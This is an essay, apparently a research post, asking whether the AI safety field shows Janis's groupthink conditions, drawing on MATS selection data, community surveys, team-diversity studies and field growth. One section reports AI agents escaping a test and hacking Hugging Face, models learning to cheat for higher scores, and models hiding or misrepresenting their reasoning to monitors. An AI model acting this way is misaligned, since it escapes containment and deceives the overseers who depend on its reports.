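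MATS scores applications in a way that favours people with experience in the kind of work it offers. For its empirical research track in 2026, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks on everything would get 100 points with directly relevant experience but only 80 with distant experience.

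This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, and MATS has separate tracks for policy and theory. But an excellent neuroscientist could lose a place to a merely good machine learning engineer. Connections also help. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. Once the analysis included other information about the people mentors took on, though, these references added little to predictions of how mentors later rated them. Knowing the right referee therefore seems to help people get into the programme more than it helps them do well there.

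### Choosing people by what they believe

Suppose 1,000 people independently study the case for an AI catastrophe, and 100 find it convincing. If those 100 become safety researchers and the other 900 return to their previous work, everyone in the new field will agree that the danger is serious, even though nobody pressured them to. An outsider who assumed this agreement was shared by everyone who had studied the question would be badly misled, because nine in ten did not find the case convincing.

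Most fields with a practical purpose, such as oncology, tend to select people who already think the problem is serious. But oncologists can see whether their patients recover, while safety researchers can't yet observe the future systems that worry them most.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* measures how applicants' beliefs relate to their chances of being shortlisted. MATS asked the 2026 applicants to rank risks from AI, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% in the highest-scoring fifth. Most of this difference arose before mentors chose, because low scorers were less likely to reach that stage.

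This doesn't show that MATS rejected people for their opinions, because applicants who have read a lot about AI safety are likely both to know the usual order of the risks and to have relevant skills. The score also predicted success only modestly. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would outscore another randomly chosen applicant about 65% of the time, and around 17 of the 188 shortlisted applicants came from the lowest-scoring fifth.

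Still, MATS says the ranking question is an effective screen that takes little effort, and recommends keeping it. Applicants can care a great deal about safety and still rank the risks in an unusual order, so a programme that screens on that order will tend to produce researchers who agree about priorities as well as about the danger.

Researchers in the field may nonetheless be less alike than they think. AE Studio asked its respondents for their own opinions and then for their guesses about the community's. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of work, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw progress in AI's abilities as incompatible with alignment research, but most did not. They did guess correctly which research directions their colleagues considered more promising.

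These opinions date from 2024, and those about AGI have probably changed since. Even so, the mismatch resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity, in which each member wrongly thinks the others agree. Researchers who privately doubt a popular view may keep quiet if they think their doubt is rarer than it is. Regular anonymous polls would be an easy remedy, and Berg and colleagues recommend something similar.

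### The Summit survey

A poll can make a field look more united than it is if the organisers choose people partly for their views. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers, and described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety.

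The respondents agreed most about the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing this. On average they wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing AI systems themselves from taking over, though they were divided on this. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed a large increase, only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

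Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to presenting this as the view of the field's leaders. He said the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing an outlook common in effective altruism and at two offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. They then gave attendees a reading list in which some of the most prominent members of that group argued for more work on takeovers by people using AI. Kulveit guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

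The organiser who replied accepted part of this. He thought it was fair for an event about existential risk to invite people who worried about it, and agreed that some popular memos had made the case Kulveit described. But the organisers soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and some they had first highlighted proved less popular than others. He thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data. His main impression was that the leaders held a wide range of views.

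Kulveit's complaint combines two problems that need different evidence. If the memos changed people's answers, early respondents should have been less concerned about human takeovers than late ones, and the organisers could check this if they recorded when each answer arrived. Choosing invitees by outlook would produce agreement even if nobody read the memos, and measuring that effect would require asking people who weren't invited.

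Another commenter named five clusters that the organisers' outlook did not describe well:

- MIRI and the people around it
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study AI safety as a social and political problem, or one involving many AI systems
- people at or close to Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee thought that about half of these clusters had been decently represented. The commenter proposed asking whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Holly Elmore for the pause campaigners, and Yudkowsky and Habryka for MIRI's circle. He guessed that the summit would do moderately well on this test. It is a better test than counting attendees because a cluster's most agreeable member may be the least useful person to invite from it.

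Even a summit that passed this test would have left out most sceptics. As another reader pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become safety leaders, and those who worry mainly about present harms usually call themselves AI ethicists. The survey is useful evidence of how one influential part of the community wants to spend its money and effort, but it can't show that the community reached those priorities by weighing all the alternatives.

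Another poll shows how much results can depend on who is asked. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked whether extra work on preventing vast suffering was more important than extra work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, its panel of 14 researchers leaned towards yes (+1.2), while respondents on a public forum leaned towards no (−1.2). Most of the panel specialised in the risk of suffering. A reader complained that nobody would say nearly half of core alignment researchers had that specialism, and CaML accepted the point.

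### Does likeness make judgement worse?

Research on teams gives little support to the idea that demographic variety by itself improves decisions. In 2007 Sujin and Irwin Horwitz combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams with more varied expertise, education and job functions performed somewhat better, while variety in age, sex and ethnicity made no detectable difference.

A much larger meta-analysis, published by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues in 2024, drew on 615 reports. On average, teams with more demographic variety, job-related variety or variety in ways of thinking performed better, but each correlation was below 0.1, so each kind of variety accounted for less than 1% of the variation in team performance. The correlations were somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which include most research. Many of the studies were of workplace teams with ordinary goals,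 so they are weak evidence about whether variety helps a research field hold accurate beliefs.

Advocates of diversity often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They imagined a problem with a finite set of possible answers, each with a value. A problem solver starts from one answer and keeps improving it until stuck. Hong and Page assumed that everyone agrees on the values, that there is a single best answer, and that no solver always finds it. They also assumed that someone in the population can improve on any answer except the best one, and that one type of solver is better on average than all the rest. Under these conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will beat an equally large group of the best individual performers from a big enough pool.

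The proof works because the population has a limited number of types. In a big enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the best type, so a group of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large random group almost certainly contains every type, so whenever one member gets stuck, another can take over, until the group reaches the best answer.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. Under its assumptions, the theorem compares a team of clones with a team that cannot fail, so it has almost no bearing on real people of varied ability. Thompson also argued that the computer simulations Hong and Page had offered in support showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, because real top experts aren't clones and a real random group may contain nobody who can solve the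 problem.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are still useful for thinking about AI safety. One is that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. This is roughly true of a bug in an experiment, but not of a forecast about future AI, where a newcomer's improvement may look like a mistake. The other is that the population always includes someone who can improve on a wrong answer. A field that selects people by belief may exclude those people, and variety in gender or nationality would make up for this only if it brought different ideas.

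How alike people in the field are might sometimes matter. Women in AE Studio's survey were more likely than men to want alignment research to include other disciplines, and slightly less likely to see alignment mainly as a matter of controlling AI. But the sample included at most about 20 women, so these differences are only a reason to check again with a larger sample.

The most direct evidence about shared beliefs comes from a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose the best of four job candidates. Each student had part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. When all three initially preferred the same wrong candidate, they hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong,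 mainly because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly.

The students were solving a problem that had a correct answer, and they had no stake in it, unlike researchers who have built careers on a view. But the result suggests that a dissenter doesn't have to be right to be useful. It is also consistent with McCauley's finding that homogeneity was among the best predictors of groupthink in Janis's cases, although he did not separate similar backgrounds from similar beliefs.

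Similarity of belief is therefore the most worrying kind. The experimental evidence that similarity matters is strongest for beliefs, and AI safety programmes and events select for shared beliefs, whereas the field's gender imbalance is much like that of the rest of AI. Narrow training is a smaller concern, and more varied expertise would probably help a little. Demographic similarity matters mainly when it means the field lacks relevant knowledge. The shortage of researchers with experience of Chinese laboratories might be an example.

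A safety programme can't be expected to fill its places with people who think safety research is pointless, but it could test whether it misses good research by preferring applicants with conventional priorities. MATS could admit a few more applicants who do well on everything except how they rank risks, and later compare their work with that of other fellows. People from outside the field should judge some of the work without knowing who did it, because mentors who share the usual priorities may also prefer research that reflects those priorities.

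## Did rapid growth after 2022 make the field looser and more varied?

Most people now working on AI safety probably joined after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and FTX collapsed. If these newcomers have few ties to the founders and think differently from them, the field should have become less prone to groupthink. But if the founders chose and trained them, growth may have spread the same opinions to more people without subjecting those opinions to more scrutiny.

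### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and the number of people in other work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from about 100 to 500. The total grew by about 40% a year, though some of that growth may come from a more thorough search in his second count.

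For the 2025 estimate, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed from their websites and publications how many people at each worked on safety. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Readers pointed out that he had entered one organisation twice, and a member of a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. But readers also thought that 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too few, and that he had missed many academics and Chinese institutes.

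The people he missed probably outnumber those he wrongly included. They also likely have the fewest ties to the core, since someone who studies safety in an ordinary computer science department may not belong to anything called an AI safety organisation. A count like this therefore makes the field look more close-knit than it is.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but other figures suggest that 1,100 is now much too low. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That would be about nine tenths of McAleese's total, which is hard to believe. The guide also cites an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 researchers and 300 people for other roles in 2026. Unless the field is much larger than McAleese thought, many of them will have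 to work elsewhere, and employers will be able to choose the candidates who fit in best.

### Two effects of growth

Growth loosens a community because people can keep up only so many working relationships, so each person knows a smaller share of the field as it grows. If each person can keep up 50, they know about 13% of their colleagues in a field of 400 people and about 5% in a field of 1,100.

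This average can hide a close-knit core. If 200 people keep all their working relationships within their own group, a quarter of the pairs in that group know each other, however many others join the field. 80,000 Hours still describes the field as "densely connected" and says this helps newcomers because a good reputation spreads quickly.

The effect of growth on opinions in the field depends on how newcomers form theirs. Suppose 80% of the original 400 people hold some view and 700 more people join. If the newcomers make up their own minds and 40% of them agree, support across the field falls to about 55%. If they learn the subject from the original members and 80% of them agree, support stays at 80%. The view then has 880 supporters, up from 320, and looks better established although nobody has found new evidence for it.

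### Who trains the newcomers?

At MATS, the number of mentors has grown faster than the number of people they train. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 trainees. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports about 100 mentors and 126 offers for the summer of 2026. Each mentor's opinions should therefore reach a smaller share of newcomers. But MATS also chooses the mentors, and it has become more selective. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in the summer of 2022, but only 27% for the winter of 2026. Many of the mentors it advertises work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and METR, so their opinions may not be independent of one another.

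Fellowship places are scarce. MATS accepted a third of applicants in its first open round but 5.7% of 2,203 in summer 2026. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, typically accepts about 3%. When so few get in, selectors' small preferences can have a large effect on who enters the field.

A reference from an AI safety organisation helps applicants to MATS, but it is not essential. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) found that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of those without, yet 140 of the 189 people shortlisted had none. MATS recommends showing reviewers this information more prominently in future rounds. That would be a mistake if the aim is to find people from outside the field's existing networks, because it could increase insiders' modest advantage.

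Persistence also seems to help. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages of selection, but among applicants who reached the last stage for empirical research, the figures were still 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have become better researchers, learned what MATS wants, or both.

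MATS has become more varied in some ways. According to MATS, women's share of applicants rose from 24% to 31% over four rounds, but their share of those who met the mentors' standard was about the same in the last round as in the first. MATS describes roughly half its fellows as international. People also take different routes through the training programmes. Of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine leading fellowships, only 139 had done more than one.

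However, many of these routes have the same funder. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. According to Bergal, its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Constellation office and university groups.

### Do they still come through effective altruism?

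In 2023, Coefficient asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each could list four influences. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. At least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding was named by 60%. The survey probably overstates the team's influence, because some respondents came through those organisations and all of them knew who was asking. It also mainly reflects people who entered between 2020 and 2022.

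Bergal's impression is that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came through effective altruism. This is plausible, since anyone who uses a chatbot can start worrying about AI without first encountering effective altruism. It also fits older evidence from ERA, a fellowship on existential risk, where personal connections and effective altruist sources brought in the most applications in an early round. If Bergal is right, surveys of effective altruists represent the people entering AI safety less well each year.

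People who enter the field without going through effective altruism can still form close ties to its core. Adam Kaufman, one of the researchers whose careers Bergal describes, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student group and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and he later trained at Redwood through MATS and took a job there. His case shows how a newcomer can soon have friends, a mentor and an employer in the same circle, but Bergal chose people who had done well, so these examples can't show how common his experience is.

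Training programmes deliberately encourage such ties. When MATS surveyed former participants in 2025, 32 credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These benefits help participants find work, and also give them a reason to stay on good terms with the people who trained them.

Newcomers may nonetheless be less committed to the founders' beliefs. One long-standing member of the community complained that half of MATS trainees finished the programme unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who helps run MATS disputed this, but agreed that trainees now spend more time on experiments than on strategy, and that more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research. MATS had offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but few trainees took much interest.

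If the complaint is even partly right, the field has become more ideologically varied. Its methods, however, may be growing more uniform. Another experienced researcher found that most projects at a MATS poster session were quick investigations rather than attempts to understand intelligence deeply. Trainees have only about three months, and a finished experiment helps them get a job more than a half-formed idea does. An applicant with no coding experience struggled to find a mentor who would make room for open-ended thinking.

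MATS already asks applicants to rank the risks from AI. It could test how much mentors shape fellows' opinions by asking mentors for the same ranking and asking fellows again a year later. If fellows had moved more towards their own mentor's ranking than towards other mentors', they probably picked up some of their opinions from their mentor. Asking fellows to explain the change would help show whether they had learned the argument or only the conclusion.

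### Have new institutions created rival centres?

Thirty of the 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list started in 2023 or later, and they employ about two fifths of the technical staff. New organisations give researchers more places to go if they fall out with an employer, but they add less variety to the field's ideas when they grow out of the same training programmes and friendships. About a tenth of alumni of the MATS training programme have co-founded organisations. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". METR has hired people who had worked for Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer.

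Government bodies differ more from the core. The British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed before 2023, account for about 135 of the 1,100 workers in McAleese's count. Government posts sometimes require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, so they can bring in people whom student groups and forums would not reach. Their staff also don't depend on Coefficient for salaries. But governments can hire from the core too, as the US Center did when it appointed Paul Christiano.

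Universities probably contribute more of the field's variety than a list of safety organisations shows. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 150 of the 954 safety papers checked had such a link. Linked researchers published far more than before, but people without those links wrote most of the new papers.

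Policy groups and security specialists have changed the field less than the headcounts suggest. McAleese's non-technical list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study how AI affects society today. Both began before 2022, so the variety they appear to add comes more from a broad definition of the field than from recent growth. The technical groups he classed under AI security had only about 21 staff in total. MATS is trying to recruit more widely. For its autumn 2026 round, it added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, and encouraged people with experience of cybersecurity, nuclear policy or US-China relations to apply.

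People at the centre of the field can also slow this growth if they think standards are falling. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that forums could tighten their moderation if weak posts crowded out good ones, and that funders could cut grants as a last resort. Both measures might protect quality, but they would leave established members to judge whether unfamiliar ideas had merit.

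### Does the field need ordinary members of the public?

Even a much larger profession would consist mostly of specialists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argued that the field had deliberately shut out the public, preferring to talk to executives and policymakers partly because its members feared that publicity would set off a race to build more powerful AI. In March, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

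Several groups are trying to reach a wider audience. The Frame Fellowship trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. GuardRail Now, run by the former television producer John Sherman, tries to explain extinction risk through things people already worry about, such as their children and local data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety campaigners lack the money to beat the AI industry and need allies who can supply votes and protesters. He argued that the people AI already harms will fight hardest.

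Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that it would drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes, and that the field would lose its reputation for expertise if the campaigning were done badly. Transformer replies that a poll found existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to get any attention.

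This is mainly a dispute about political power, and winning it would not necessarily improve the field's judgement. Most people can't check a claim about a model's inner workings, so they are not the qualified critics Janis had in mind. They could still challenge assumptions about how employers will use AI or which rules voters will accept, but campaigners would have to ask them what the field has got wrong, as well as looking for better ways to explain its conclusions. A movement that recruits people with a message its leaders have already chosen will attract those who agree with it, and may strengthen their sense of belonging to a side.

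### Which of Janis's conditions has growth weakened?

In the wider field, growth has clearly weakened cohesion. Most members cannot know one another, and many probably do not want to belong to a movement. Growth has also made the field less insulated and less homogeneous, because more of the work now comes from universities and governments, whose staff have other employers, colleagues and reasons for taking up the subject.

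The core has probably changed less. It has more mentors and organisations than in 2022, but its members can still share offices, friends and a main funder, and they choose many of the people who join them. Growth may even have given its leaders more influence, since many new junior researchers have to learn from a much smaller number of senior ones. The evidence is weakest on procedures. A field can triple in size without changing how grant panels hear objections or how laboratories decide that a model is safe.

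## Do existential stakes and short timelines create the stress Janis described?

Many people in AI safety think AI could soon cause a catastrophe. In a February 2026 poll ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, leaders' median estimates were AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. But Janis's condition, which he called a provocative situational context, is narrower than fear of a catastrophe. It combines an outside threat with little hope of improving on the leader's plan, and it includes temporarily low self-esteem after a recent failure, an overly difficult decision or a moral dilemma. AI companies fit this description better than the rest of the field.

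### Which parts of the condition are present?

Janis defined threat partly as the fear of failure or defeat, and Turner and colleagues argue that a threat has to endanger the group's good opinion of itself. Human extinction doesn't fit these descriptions well, since it would affect the field's critics as much as safety researchers and wouldn't single out the researchers as incompetent. AI companies face threats closer to what Janis had in mind, such as losing to a rival or being blamed for an accident. For an independent researcher, the nearest equivalent may be being publicly wrong about a forecast.

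Some members of the field want to pause AI development, while others want to build AI cautiously or rely on government rules, so there is no single leader's plan for people to cling to. People inside a company may have less choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) called pausing infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An employee who agrees with him about pausing has ruled out the main alternative to the company's plan.

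The collapse of FTX was a failure for effective altruism, but it was four years ago and had little to do with research. OpenAI had a more relevant failure in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. That may have shaken the staff responsible for containing the agents. Researchers elsewhere who had warned about such accidents had more reason to feel vindicated.

Of the sources of stress Janis described, overly difficult decisions are the clearest match. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on debates inside the two companies for the news site Axios. Researchers there had found no technical way to control the most advanced models. Training by trial and error had taught models to cheat for higher scores. Some models also hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts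 of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

The companies' staff also face a moral dilemma. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Staff at such a company must either help build a technology they fear or leave and give up a chance to make it safer. Researchers elsewhere face milder dilemmas, such as whether to publish a finding that could also help developers build more powerful AI.

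These pressures meet Janis's condition only if they lower people's self-esteem, which they may not do for people who enjoy hard problems. Burnout surveys could help test this, but an overall score would not be enough. Standard questionnaires cover exhaustion, cynicism about the job and the feeling of achieving little, and only the last is close to what Janis meant. Researchers would also need to compare safety staff with other engineers at the same company, since long hours may be causing burnout in both groups.

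### What does stress do to judgement?

Janis developed his ideas about hope and time with the psychologist Leon Mann in a 1977 book on decision-making. According to their conflict theory, a person facing a serious choice considers four questions:

- Is it risky to carry on as before?
- Is it risky to change?
- Is there any hope of finding a better option?
- Is there enough time to look for one?

People search carefully when the answer to all four is yes. If both courses look risky and they have no hope of a better option, they tend towards "defensive avoidance". They put off the decision, leave it to someone else or talk up the option they already have. If they have hope but no time, they tend towards "hypervigilance", a state close to panic in which they seize on any option that seems to offer quick relief.

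The theory suggests that short timelines and despair should cause different problems. A researcher who switches projects with each new model release looks hypervigilant, and more time would help. An employee who sees no alternative to the company's strategy, and so dwells on its merits, is closer to groupthink and needs a credible alternative.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations become rigid in similar ways when threatened, taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on their most practised responses. Staw and colleagues based this thesis on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

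Falling back on habit can work well against a familiar danger, but a later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014), concludes that it often works badly against one that is large, new and unforeseen. Advanced AI is large and new, but people who have warned about it for two decades did foresee it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) still called for research into which threats cause rigidity, in what circumstances, and how the effects develop over time. The thesis is therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting how a particular group will behave.

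There is more direct evidence that pressure makes groups less tolerant of dissent. In 1991 Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster studied groups of Israeli scouts trying to agree on a campsite. In each group, one member secretly working with the researchers disagreed with the rest, and the others judged this person more harshly when the disagreement came close to the deadline than when it came earlier. In a 1966 experiment, John Darley found that people conformed more when they expected an electric shock.

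Historical cases give less support to time pressure as a cause of groupthink. Esser reports that Moorhead and two colleagues wanted to give time pressure a larger role in the theory after studying the *Challenger* disaster. But neither McCauley nor Tetlock and colleagues found that it helped predict groupthink across the cases they compared. Perhaps a deadline makes people impatient with a dissenter without necessarily changing the decision.

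Turner and colleagues ran the best test of threat, an experiment in which some groups expected others to see a video of their failure. The 60 groups of three students had to advise a factory where a slow worker was holding up the assembly line. The table shows the average quality of their solutions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a shared identity | 3.40 | 2.39 |
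| Group without one | 2.32 | 3.87 |

Threat seems to have helped groups with little in common and harmed close-knit ones. The harm could have been due to chance, but a further experiment with 41 close-knit groups also found that threatened groups made worse decisions. In that experiment, the researchers told some of the threatened groups that background music would probably spoil their performance. These groups made better decisions than threatened groups without this excuse. Earlier tests had shown that the music itself made no difference.

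Turner and colleagues think the excuse helped because the groups no longer had to protect their image. If so, researchers who openly say that alignment may be too hard to solve in time could have some protection from groupthink, because failure would embarrass them less. A company that has told investors and the public it can build AI safely has more of an image to protect. Applying an experiment on students to AI safety is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that the threat to a group's reputation may matter more than the size of the danger.

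Some kinds of pressure reduce conformity. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, Marceline Kroon and colleagues told some groups they would have to answer for their decisions. Members of these groups argued more, found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. Outside evaluators might have a similar effect on a company's safety team if the team expects them to examine its reasoning as well as its results.

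### A crisis meeting is not like years of worry

Most groupthink experiments last less than an hour, whereas some people have worried about AI for 20 years. They can't have been alarmed the whole time. They get used to the idea, or find it unbearable and leave the field. Findings about acute stress may apply poorly to those who remain.

Janis's cases include both brief and prolonged stress. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, while the decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam stretched from 1964 to 1967. Johnson's advisers had plenty of time to reconsider, but avoided doing so. Long-lasting worry about AI is more likely to cause the kind of trouble seen in the Vietnam case, where people become attached to a strategy they have defended many times.

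Acute stress is more likely when a laboratory is deciding whether to release a model before a competitor does, or is dealing with an accident. Meetings in these situations resemble the scouts' situation much more than ordinary research does. A laboratory could check its records to see whether staff raise fewer objections in the last days before a release, and whether colleagues treat people worse for objecting. Since groups normally move toward agreement as a deadline approaches, it should compare rushed releases with releases that had no close competitor.

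### Does urgency change how people do research?

Short timelines give researchers a reason to skip slow checks. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer how someone who expects AGI within two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." The same article links this hurry to researchers' impatience with peer review and their preference for hiring people they already know.

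However, each of these habits has another explanation. Machine learning researchers commonly share their work before it is reviewed, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter. Small organisations everywhere tend to hire acquaintances, and projects at MATS are quick partly because the programme is short. Comparing colleagues who do similar work at the same organisation would help to isolate the effect of urgency. If those with the shortest timelines skip outside review more often, urgency is probably part of the reason.

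Worry might also bias researchers who are not in a hurry. Transformer quotes a paper on AI "scheming" which warns that researchers who are concerned about AI may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. More time would not remove this bias. It would help more if the person judging what a model did didn't know which result the researchers expect.

### Did pressure produce agreement in late 2026?

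In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. It described companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is close to Janis's idea of an external threat. But the request was modest enough that people who wanted to slow down immediately could sign it alongside people who only wanted the option.

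By November the companies' staff disagreed about what to do next. Mills reported that some thought they could fix the problems with controlling the strongest models, while others wanted their companies to stop training new ones. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

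Amodei published his essay six days after the Axios report. In it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the passage on LessWrong.

People in the wider community criticised the essay within two days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed parts of it but called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably a deal with China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), called even Anthropic's best safety practices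 "woefully inadequate", but agreed with Amodei that new federal rules should not weaken companies' legal liability.

The critics also disputed how much the delay would achieve. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely slows the field.

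Anthropic's decision doesn't fit the threat-rigidity thesis very well. An AI company's most practised response is to train the next model, and Anthropic delayed doing so. The chief executive's announcement of the decision is weak evidence that control passed into fewer hands, because chief executives make such decisions in calm periods too.

This open argument doesn't show that people were equally frank inside the companies. Lifland and Mowshowitz don't work for Anthropic. The employees who spoke to Axios did so anonymously, perhaps because of confidentiality rules or fear for their jobs. They may have told a reporter things they would not say in a meeting, much as Schlesinger kept his strongest objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion for a memorandum. Mowshowitz also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices because the company hires for cultural fit, which would make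 its staff look more united than they are.

In Janis's account of Vietnam, Johnson's advisers tolerated a doubter who kept his objections inside the group and did not challenge its basic assumptions. The president greeted one such adviser, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Employees who tell a journalist that their company should stop training models are not dissenters of this kind, because they take their objections outside the group and challenge its basic assumptions.

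But nobody in these exchanges argued that the danger from AI was small. Someone who thought so would have had little reason to leak a safety concern or demand a longer delay. The events of late 2026 are therefore good evidence that people under pressure still argued about how to respond to the danger, but almost no evidence about whether anyone in the field feels free to question the danger itself.

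### Isn't urgency reasonable if the danger is real?

If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, waiting months for peer review might be irresponsible. Janis accepted a version of this point, warning that encouraging everyone to air objections could lead to long, damaging debates when a crisis needed an immediate answer.

This is a good defence of hurrying, but it doesn't show that people think well when they hurry. The danger in the Cuban missile crisis was real, and Kennedy still changed how his advisers worked so that they would argue properly. If deadlines make people less patient with dissenters, there is no reason to expect important deadlines to be different.

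Short timelines are also a weaker reason for skipping checks than they appear. Suppose a team needs six months for each project, an outside check adds six weeks, and 30% of projects contain a serious mistake that the check would catch. In two years, the team could finish four unchecked projects, of which on average 2.8 would be sound and 1.2 wrong. If it checked every project, it would finish 3.2, publish the 2.24 sound ones and discard the rest. The team would publish 0.56 fewer sound results and 1.2 fewer wrong ones, so checking is worthwhile if a wrong result does at least 47% as much harm as a sound one does good. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the threshold rises to 78%.

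Over ten years the team would finish five times as many projects either way, and both thresholds would stay the same. In this example, having less time left is no reason to check less. It would be a reason only if a check would finish after people needed the result, as a three-month conference review might. The team could then ask a sceptical outsider to spend two days looking for the worst mistake instead.

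## Do rationalist norms protect the community from conformity?

Asking a sceptical outsider to look for a project's worst mistake is the kind of routine that Janis thought prevented groupthink. He counted a lack of methodical procedures among the conditions for groupthink, and it is probably one of the easiest to fix, since a group can change how it runs meetings without changing its members.

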